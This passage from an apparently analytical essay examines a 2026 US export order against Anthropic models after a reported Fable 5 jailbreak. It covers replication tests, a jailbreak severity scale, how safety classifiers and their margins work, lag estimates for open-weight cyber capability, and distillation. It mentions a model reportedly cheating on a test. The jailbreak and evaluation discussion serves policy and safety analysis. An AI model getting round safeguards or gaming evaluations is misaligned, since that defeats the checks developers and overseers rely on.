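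The signatories also expected the advantage of American models to be short-lived. According to SC Media, they wrote that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones, and that the Chinese government probably had additional, unpublished capabilities. They asked officials to impose only the restrictions that public safety requires and to base them on scientific evidence.

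Zack Korman, co-founder of the AI security company Embroidery, said that the letter's statements "contradict each other". Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist who opposed the government's directive, criticised signatories who had earlier described Mythos as a threat and now played down its abilities.

Korman noticed a tension that matters for the availability argument. The signatories said both that the order had taken "the best models" from defenders and that other models did the same work. If GPT-5.5 is an adequate substitute for attackers, it should be one for defenders too, and the order then did defenders little harm.

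The signatories could answer that a weaker model may find the one flaw an attacker needs, but a defender has to find every flaw, and a slightly better model may help a great deal with that. The order also removed Mythos 5, which Alex Stamos, who led the letter, considered more capable than Fable 5. He told Axios that nobody could give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask for all its security bugs. He added that Amazon had not claimed otherwise.

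### Anthropic's replication test

Over the two weeks after the order, Anthropic reviewed the Amazon report with the government and with Amazon, and gave the same tasks to other models. It published the results on 30 June. The flaws that Fable 5 had found were also within reach of many weaker models, among them Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. All eight models that Anthropic listed could also produce the one exploit demonstration:

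- five of its own, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8
- two from OpenAI, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5
- Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no capability unique to Mythos and had only given access to routine defensive work.

Kimi K2.7 is the most important model on the list because the US government could not have recalled an open-weight Chinese model. The government could have restricted the other seven by writing to two American companies, so their availability depended partly on its own decisions. The result for Kimi shows that this behaviour would have remained available whatever officials did about American models.

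But Anthropic ran the test itself and had a large commercial interest in the outcome. It published no success rates or numbers of attempts. The phrase "could produce" covers a model that produces the demonstration once in fifty tries, which is a poorer substitute than one that succeeds every time. The tasks were also narrow. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the Amazon researchers used open-source code with publicly recorded flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Success on such code does not show that a model can find unknown flaws in real systems.

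Moussouris provides the closest thing to an independent check. Anthropic chose her and privately gave her the Amazon report, and she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. She told TechCrunch that other models could find the bugs in the paper, and Emerging Pictures' *Cybersecurity Experts Warn US Ban on Anthropic's Most Advanced AI Models* repeats her remarks. She did not say that she had run those models herself, and she had also signed the open letter. By her account, her colleagues who signed had not read the report, so their statement about GPT-5.5 and Kimi is not a second check.

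Anthropic also reports that researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This secondhand assessment covers only the safeguards and does not confirm that the eight models matched Fable 5.

thezvi proposed a more informative experiment. Evaluators would take real software with a flaw that Mythos had managed to exploit and weaker models had not. They would then compare people using Fable 5 and the reported technique with people using Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. If the first group did better, the jailbreak would have given access to something new. Anthropic's test could not show this, because it started from what the Amazon researchers had already obtained.

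### A minor finding about a powerful model

Two claims were mixed together in the debate, that Amazon's finding showed nothing new and that the model offers nothing new. Anthropic made only the first claim. In the same post as its replication results, it said that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws "more effectively than any other model" and better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic said that Fable 5, which has the same underlying model, offers no such unique offensive capabilities, but it attributed this to the safeguards.

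The signatories' phrase "not uniquely good" describes the models themselves, so it conflicts with Anthropic's own assessment. Unlike the signatories defending it, Anthropic agreed with the administration that Mythos had passed a level other models had not reached. Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how much a narrow jailbreak revealed about the safeguards between the public and that capability.

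Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, found the same confusion in reports about a Chinese model. A security research firm had told the Wall Street Journal that Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 equalled Mythos. Kahn thought the firm's description showed only that GLM-5.2 could spot many of the same flaws as Mythos. He saw no indication that it could carry out hacks on its own, as Mythos can, but expected some open model to do so within months.

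The formula for the substitution rate can show where the disagreement lies if it includes the safeguards. Keep *s* as before, let *H* be the harm that misusers would do with the full Mythos capability, and let *p* be the share of that harm that would get past Fable 5's safeguards. Blocking Fable 5 then removes

*p* × *H* × (1 − *s*).

Suppose that *H* is 100 and that only a tenth of misusers could find an equivalent for autonomous attacks, so *s* is 0.1. If safeguards stop 99% of the harm, the block prevents 0.9 units of harm. If they stop only 80%, it prevents 18. These invented numbers show that a block can be nearly useless even when *s* is low, provided the safeguards hold. Anthropic's replication test showed that *s* was close to 1 for one minor behaviour. The administration was worried about *p* for the other behaviours, and a bypass can be evidence about *p* even if its first output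 is harmless.

Anthropic had a reason to think that this bypass was only weak evidence about *p*. Its classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as one for a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones. They also deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this buffer the "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A minor jailbreak gets requests in the margin, or sometimes ambiguous ones, past the classifiers, but not clearly harmful ones. Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor. If it was right, Amazon had not defeated the block on clearly harmful requests.

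The strongest evidence against a low *p* came from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. According to thezvi, Fable 5's model card, Anthropic's published account of its testing, recorded a substantial jailbreak by the institute. The institute also said it was making progress towards a universal jailbreak, which would raise *p* much more than the Amazon finding did. The availability of GPT-5.5 would not be a counterargument, because GPT-5.5 lacks the capabilities that a universal jailbreak would unlock.

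### A scale for jailbreaks

The severity scale that Anthropic began drafting with other companies after the dispute has four criteria:

1. **Capability gain.** This is the comparison with existing tools and weaker models. A jailbreak scores high if it significantly accelerates even experts.
2. **Breadth.** For how many different offensive tasks does the same technique work?
3. **Ease of weaponization.** Does an attacker need skilled prompting and many retries, or does a single prompt work?
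4. **Discoverability.** How easily can someone else obtain the technique?

On Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on capability gain, because every model Anthropic tested produced the same demonstration. It would also score low on breadth. The availability argument would therefore become part of the scale. A government that adopted the scale would have to check what other models can do before it acted, and nobody is known to have done this systematically in June.

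Measuring capability gain would settle a dispute over what a particular jailbreak released, but it is a poor way to judge what the jailbreak shows about the safeguards. A technique that yields only trivial results today may be a first step towards a universal jailbreak. Scoring breadth partly accounts for this, since a technique that works on many tasks scores higher, but only after somebody has tried it on them. Evaluators would need to test how far a new technique can be extended before scoring it.

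For the most severe jailbreaks, such as those that attackers are using against power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to begin deploying mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock and a programme through which outside researchers can submit jailbreaks. At the end of June, it had not explained how the four scores would combine, or who would decide if a developer and a government scored the same jailbreak differently. Kahn noticed that the initial group did not include OpenAI, although GPT-5.5 was the model Anthropic most often compared with its own.

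### What ended the order

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases, but it also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model worse for defenders, and these false alarms partly support her prediction.

Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same flaws and reproduced the demonstration in Anthropic's test. Judging by that test, the repair barely hinders someone who wants that result, unless Opus 4.8 refuses. It does make Fable 5's safeguards cover the gap that officials had complained about.

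Anthropic also committed to giving designated government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that officials can test both before broad release. It will report significant jailbreaks and misuse patterns quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report for Reuters that Lutnick's final letter also recorded a promise to inform the government of any malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

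The public record does not show how much weight the availability argument carried. Anthropic made it to officials on 12 June, telling them that other models could do what Amazon had shown, but the order stayed in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote in the partial approval of 26 June that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. His 30 June announcement, quoted in FOX Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, also referred to diversion risks. None of the published passages mentions what rival models can do.

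The availability argument may still have helped. Anthropic reviewed the evidence with officials, and its results could have persuaded them that the finding was minor and that a narrow repair would be enough. They did not demand a model that nobody could jailbreak, which Anthropic had said was impossible. But Sacks had already said on 13 June that the administration would lift the controls once Anthropic fixed the problem. The settlement fits that offer, so officials could have agreed to it without accepting the availability argument.

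The argument also does not address every reason officials may have had. The order covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had the cyber capabilities that Fable 5's safeguards withhold, so a bypass of those safeguards cannot explain why those users lost access. Semafor reported that officials were concerned about Mythos reaching partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak. If officials did fear that the full model would leak, tests of minor flaws on Kimi K2.7 would not address that fear.

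On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick about the availability argument (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether the capability was unique to one developer or model, whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, also had it, and whether the department had evaluated all of them against the same standard. They requested the results by 26 June. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department under secretary responsible for export controls, told Congress that the restrictions were based on national security concerns. He called them a step towards objective standards for the whole government (Swift, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*, 2026).

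### Criticism of the procedure

Many critics would have objected to the order even if Fable 5 had been uniquely dangerous. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, accepted that the government might sometimes need to restrict exports of frontier models. But he told CyberScoop that such decisions needed a "transparent, risk-based process with clear rules and consistent standards", and called on Congress to write one into law. He questioned whether national security or the administration's hostility to Anthropic had driven the decision. In a letter of 4 August, Sen. Warner's office (2026) raised concerns about process, transparency and strategic effect, and noted that the department and Anthropic had negotiated the settlement out of public view.

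The suspicion of hostility followed earlier disputes between Anthropic and the administration. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought limits on their use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and in March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk". Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who served briefly in the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Sacks denied that the order was connected to the earlier disputes.

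Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and an export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the power he invoked. Others questioned whether it applied, because Anthropic's customers use its models remotely and do not receive a copy. The four House members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the law sets out for emerging technologies. Kessler said that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic did not sue. thezvi thought it might well have won, but that a lawsuit would probably have ended any chance of a settlement.

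Allies also objected to the order's scope. The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked the administration to exempt British citizens and companies, and it refused. An official told the New York Post that exempting any country would be "completely illogical".

The shutdown made dependence on an American model look risky to companies that use AI. Kahn wrote that customers, especially in Europe, now saw a need for alternatives, and that many more American businesses were talking about open-source models, the most capable of which are Chinese. The order may therefore have moved some legitimate users towards models that the US government cannot recall.

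## Comparable capability and how far rivals trail

Anthropic's replication test in June compared models on a few narrow tasks, while the official who rejected the comparison was thinking of everything Mythos could do. They disagreed partly because "comparable", the word on which premise 1 rests, has at least three meanings:

- **One task.** Two models do a particular thing about equally well, such as answering science questions or writing an exploit for a known flaw.
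- **One domain.** They are about equal across a whole field, such as cyber attacks or biology.
- **General ability.** They have about the same average score over many fields.

Two models with equal averages can differ widely in one field, and two that are equal on one task can differ on the next.

### One model on seven tests

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the clearest illustration. The US testing body ran the same tests on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), and on leading American models. It turned off the American models' system-level safeguards so that refusals would not lower their scores. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

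| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 | Advanced school mathematics | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad-level science problems | 74.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in public software | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
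| CTF Archive Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench | Building exploits for flaws in the Chrome browser | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 came within two points of Mythos Preview in school mathematics and graduate science, but scored less than half as high at building exploits. In software, it trailed by 14 points on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and by 38 points on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private. GPT-5.5, the other American model, beat Mythos Preview at hacking puzzles but clearly lost to it at building exploits.

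CAISI also combined its results to estimate overall ability. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, was similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in general ability and to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in cyber ability. The model was therefore about six months behind in general ability and four months behind in cyber, the domain that worried officials most.

Neither figure applies to biology, where OpenAI had already found in its own tests that gpt-oss matched o3 on some tasks and trailed it on others. Evaluators have published far fewer estimates of the lag for biology than for cyber and general ability, so a claim that rivals match a model in biology needs separate evidence.

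### DeepSeek's releases and independent tests

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons through a problem before answering. A newsletter from that month, listed in *Open-weight models* by the research organisation Epoch AI, presented R1 as a rival to OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an independent analysis of the WeirdML benchmark, describes R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model, released four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, but finds that it had not caught up.

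A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI, a US government body, tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders were indecisive. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation that found DeepSeek's models behind the best American ones. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but they think the newer GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that companies pay Anthropic for.

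DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, it was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI (2026) found it similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old. These results are consistent because V4 Pro also did well on CAISI's mathematics tests, scoring 96% or 97% on each, but fell behind on tests that DeepSeek had not reported. It scored 44% on PortBench and 46% on a partly secret test of abstract reasoning, compared with 78% and 79% for GPT-5.5. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to rule out a faulty set-up.

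CAISI's method helps to explain why the choice of tests matters so much. It borrows item response theory from school examinations, treating a model as a pupil with ability θ and a task as a question with difficulty δ. The probability that the model succeeds is

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − θ)),

where exp is the exponential function. CAISI converts ability into points, and 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro had 800 points and GPT-5.5 had 1,260, so on any given task GPT-5.5's odds would be about 14 times as good. If V4 Pro solves an easy task 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it 99.6% of the time, and the two look equal. If V4 Pro solves a hard task 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 61% of the time. A developer that reports mostly easy tests can show near-equality without misstating a single score.

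Another weakness of the formula is that it gives each model a single ability, so it can't represent a model that is strong in mathematics and weak at hacking. CAISI's separate cyber estimate for GLM-5.2 avoids part of that problem. CAISI's duties include advancing American leadership in AI, so a second opinion on its findings about Chinese models is useful. The UK's AI Security Institute provides one in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* V4 Pro matched a model five months older on short cyber tasks, but on a long simulated attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even when it was released.

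### Estimates of the lag

Epoch AI measures general ability with its Capabilities Index, a single score compiled from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. They counted the two as matched if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the scores. The average lag was four months, or six months when they required the open model's estimated score to be higher.

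Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 is an example of how the stricter rule works in Epoch's data. Released on 20 April 2026, it scored 151.6, above GPT-5.1 (13 November 2025) at 149.7 but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (18 November 2025) at 153.5. It was therefore at least five months behind on the day of its release and at least six months behind by 28 May. The lag grows every day until somebody publishes a better open model. UK AISI's estimate compares release dates, so it leaves out this growth, while Epoch's daily average includes it.

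In July 2026, UK AISI put the lag in cyber ability at four to seven months. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, and GLM-5.2 matched models four months older at all four difficulty levels. On a long simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute considers this result weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and because a model with the hacking skill may still fail to carry out a long plan. Through most of 2025, its internal tests had put the lag at six to ten months.

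Newer figures do not suggest that the gap is still closing. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch, October 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored where the closed frontier had stood six to seven months earlier. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* gives a figure of about 5.7 months from a Lyptus Research study that used 291 tasks.

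| Estimate by | Models compared | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| Epoch AI, as reported by ChinaTalk | Chinese and American | General | About 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models | General | About 6 months |
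| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models | Cyber | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Open-weight and closed | Cyber | 5.7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 and closed models | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch's estimates of how far open-weight and Chinese models trail differ by three months, even though the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese. Applying the stricter rule removes most of that difference, which suggests that the difference comes largely from the method.

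Most known errors make the lag look shorter than it is. Epoch warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers train harder towards the public ones. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Other errors make the lag look longer. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through third-party hosts, which may serve a degraded version. UK AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

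### How soon others matched Mythos Preview

Within months of April 2026, other developers matched several of the abilities that had led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview. This case is therefore among the best evidence for the availability argument.

UK AISI's simulated attack, The Last Ones, has 32 steps in a company network of about 20 machines, and the institute estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it became the second model to complete a simulation of this kind. By May, GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, and a newer version of Mythos had finished it in 6 of 10. The institute concluded that the recent gains were not confined to one family of models.

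In July an open-weight model, Kimi K3, also finished the attack, succeeding in 1 run out of 10, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot published the weights soon afterwards under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. By then four publicly released closed models had finished the attack, and the two best succeeded in 6 and 7 runs out of 10. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

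A single success shows that an attacker who can try repeatedly might get through a small, poorly defended network, but it does not show that Kimi K3 is as good as Mythos. The simulation also has no active defenders and does not penalize a model for setting off security alerts. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run code of its choice on the target, the most severe result, whereas the best models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

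GLM-5.3 closed that gap in August. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it can build complete exploits autonomously, as Mythos Preview could. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthropic was again assessing a rival's model. In June it had cited a Chinese open-weight model in its own defence, but this time it was warning about one. CAISI's own assessment of 17 September, which Fasano and colleagues cite, also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

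Barry's estimate is less favourable to GLM-5.3. A lag of six to seven months at its August release would put it level with models from January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared. The two findings are compatible if GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview at exploiting one browser component but trails it across cyber security as a whole.

Tests by the security company Irregular support that reading. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 finished 3 of 13 multistage attack scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Closed models had begun to show similar progress with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The leading closed models finished 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios in separate tests, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. The sets of scenarios were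 not identical, but the gap is too large for that to be the only cause.

Irregular also found that memorisation can inflate results on well-known software. When it planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs it reviewed. A model that remembers the original file can spot what has changed. Closed models do this too, so any comparison on public code may partly measure how much each model has memorised.

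A November test avoided the problem by using newly built web applications. The Israeli company A Security used each model to drive the same system of four cooperating agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the planted flaws in every run, and that GLM-5.3 was the only model to find all of them at least once in three runs. Both models matched or beat five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. This supports Bruce Schneier's claim that cheaper models can do the work of stronger ones with better prompting, at least for this task. But an attacker would need to build or obtain something like the four-agent system, which was built by a professional security firm.

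Price is a minor obstacle. At the developers' prices, a full-length run of The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

### Dating a model by its public release

Most lag estimates count from the day a developer releases a model. If the leading developer holds a finished model back and its rival does not, the estimate will be too short:

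lead in capability = measured lag + leader's holding time − rival's holding time.

ChinaTalk argues that release dates understate the gap between the United States and China. OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months before release, while there is evidence that Chinese laboratories rush to release theirs. The author therefore adds about two months to Epoch's estimate of seven, for a total of about nine. The added two months are a personal estimate, and outsiders can rarely check when a company finished training a model. Epoch's index also leaves out models that lack enough public test results.

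In the Mythos case, the estimated lag depends heavily on the starting date. If GLM-5.3 did equal Mythos Preview at building exploits, Z.ai was about two months behind counting from 9 June, when the launch of Fable 5 first gave the general public access to a model of that class. Counting from April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the lag was four months. Anthropic had the model before it announced it, so its lead in capability was longer still.

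The start date for measuring a rival's lag depends on the argument. Someone who fears that China will overtake the United States should include the time a model spends inside the company before release, because the developer can use it to build the next one. A regulator who wants to know how long a block would keep a capability from misusers should count from the day the developer would otherwise have released the model until an equivalent becomes available to them.

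### Available now, available behind safeguards, or expected

If Anthropic's results for the open-weight Kimi K2.7 are right, the argument that the capability "already exists" was true of the software flaws and the exploit demonstration in the Amazon report when the June order arrived.

The claim was weaker for long autonomous attacks. GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones, but it was a closed model, so comparable capability existed only behind a rival's safeguards. That supports the argument only if misusers could get past those safeguards, or if the safeguards were no better than Anthropic's.

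In June, open-weight models were still only forecast to match Mythos at autonomous attack. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Andrew Strait, a senior UK AISI official, said early that month that open models might be only five to seven months behind and could soon reach Mythos-like ability. If GLM-5.3's exploit results are the test, the match came after about four months, sooner than Logan Graham's shortest forecast of six months in *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What*.

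The time open models take to catch up varies, so one accurate forecast does not make the next one reliable. Open developers took more than a year to match GPT-4 but four months to produce a first strong competitor to o1-preview. UK AISI warned in July that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag did not predict whether open models would repeat the jumps in capability made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. By November, open models had repeated them for exploits in Chrome's V8 engine, but GLM-5.3 was still far behind the leading closed models in Irregular's multistage scenarios.

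## Whether rivals' capability depends on the release

Rivals learn from the models they are trying to match, so blocking a release could also delay the substitute. Estimates of the lag don't capture this delay, because they measure how long rivals took to catch up while the leading American models were on sale. The availability argument assumes that rivals would arrive on the same date with or without a block. If a release speeds up the substitute, the developer's own release would help to create the product it cites as a reason not to block.

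Nearly all the evidence concerns Chinese developers following American ones. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States. They think the important question is how large the gap would be if American developers slowed down. ChinaTalk calls following a leader at lower cost "drafting", after cyclists who ride behind others to reduce wind resistance.

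### Training on a leader's outputs

The best-documented way for rivals to use a released model to improve their own is distillation. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, AI policy researcher Toner (2026) described it as prompting one model for outputs that can be used to train another. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic object when competitors distil their models, which breaches their terms of service.

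Distillation lets a follower skip much of the most expensive work. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American companies spend more than half of their computing on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A competitor can train on the resulting models' answers and avoid much of the trial and error. In one DeepSeek experiment, training on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. DeepSeek was copying its own model, so the experiment shows that distillation works, but not how well it works on a competitor's closed model.

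In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. By September it had counted more than 180 million messages from five Chinese companies in five months, over 151 million of them from Alibaba.

The most direct evidence that a release helps a rival comes from MiniMax's campaign to collect answers from Anthropic's models, which Anthropic detected while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected the campaign to it within 24 hours. This is Anthropic's account of a competitor, and it does not show how much the new model's answers improved MiniMax's own models.

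The gains from distillation also spread between developers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that once one Chinese developer has copied an American model, other Chinese developers can distil from that developer's model. Blocking the American model after it has been copied cannot undo the copying.

### Methods, data, theft and ideas

A follower can also reuse methods that a leader has shown to work, without paying for the experiments that failed. The LessWrong post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests that the cost of reaching a level somebody has already reached may fall as much as 60-fold in a year. A commenter thought this too high, but a common estimate of threefold too low. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* cites people who say that in China, DeepSeek openly publishes a base model close to the frontier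 and other companies close the remaining gap with further training.

That training needs data and "environments", sets of practice tasks in which a program scores the model's attempts. Leading developers pay a premium for the newest ones, and sellers often offer them more widely and far more cheaply months later. Holding back a finished model would do little to prevent those later sales, because its developer has already bought the data.

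Theft doesn't depend on a release either. Spies can steal the weights of an unreleased model, and a longer hold gives them more time to do it.

Ideas spread through announcements as well as releases. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which one company's breakthrough persuades others that they can do it too. Several companies built reasoning models after OpenAI released o1, and a small academic team came close to reproducing the protein-shape predictor AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. In AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, a source says DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT. On this reasoning, rivals learned what was possible from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026, even though few people could use the model.

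A released model can also help its competitors' engineers directly. Anthropic tried to prevent this with Fable 5. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's published account of the model, which describes limits on Claude's effectiveness for people building frontier language models. The stated aim was to avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate" its terms. Anthropic therefore accepted that a release could speed up its rivals. Three days later, it argued that the capability that prompted the order was already widely available.

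### How researchers estimate the effect

The most cited figure comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. According to ChinaTalk, its researchers start with the leading American companies' computing power, which is about 16 times that of the leading Chinese companies, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP then estimates that distillation lets the Chinese companies make up about 6.5 of those months, based on scarce evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments.

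80,000 Hours translates the 6.5 months into four times as many chips for China. The two figures agree if each doubling of computing is worth the same amount of time. Sixteen is four doublings, so the relation is

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(computing advantage).

Recovering half of the 13-month lead is then worth two doublings, which cuts the effective advantage from 16 times to 4 times and leaves a lead of 6.5 months. That is close to the average lag of seven months that Epoch AI found for Chinese models since 2023. But the match doesn't confirm that distillation narrowed the gap, because more efficient training, theft or an error in the 13-month figure could also explain a lag of that size.

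The result is also sensitive to the first number. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* uses an American advantage of about five times and a lead of three to six months. By the same formula, a fivefold advantage should give a lead of about 7.5 months, so all forms of catching up together would need to account for only 1.5 to 4.5 months. ChinaTalk's author, by contrast, suspects that drafting is worth more than 6.5 months, since the IFP figure covers only distillation.

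Other estimates add limited support. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. He co-wrote IFP's report *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), so his estimate may not be independent of IFP's. Anthropic has written that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping distillation and closing loopholes in chip controls. Anthropic has a commercial interest in both measures, and its figure does not separate their effects.

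Two specialists who train models are more sceptical. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, judges the impact of the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February as "very mixed". He writes that copying a specific skill can bring large gains, but that much distillation is routine data processing that many models could do, and that nobody outside knows how much use went undetected. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, says that distilled data mostly gives a model its starting point and that the real leaps come from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In Beren's view, Chinese companies could hire domestic experts to write such data, but distil because it is much cheaper and easier. If so, cutting them off would raise their costs and slow them down, but they could recover some of the 6.5 months.

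### What Chinese developers do themselves

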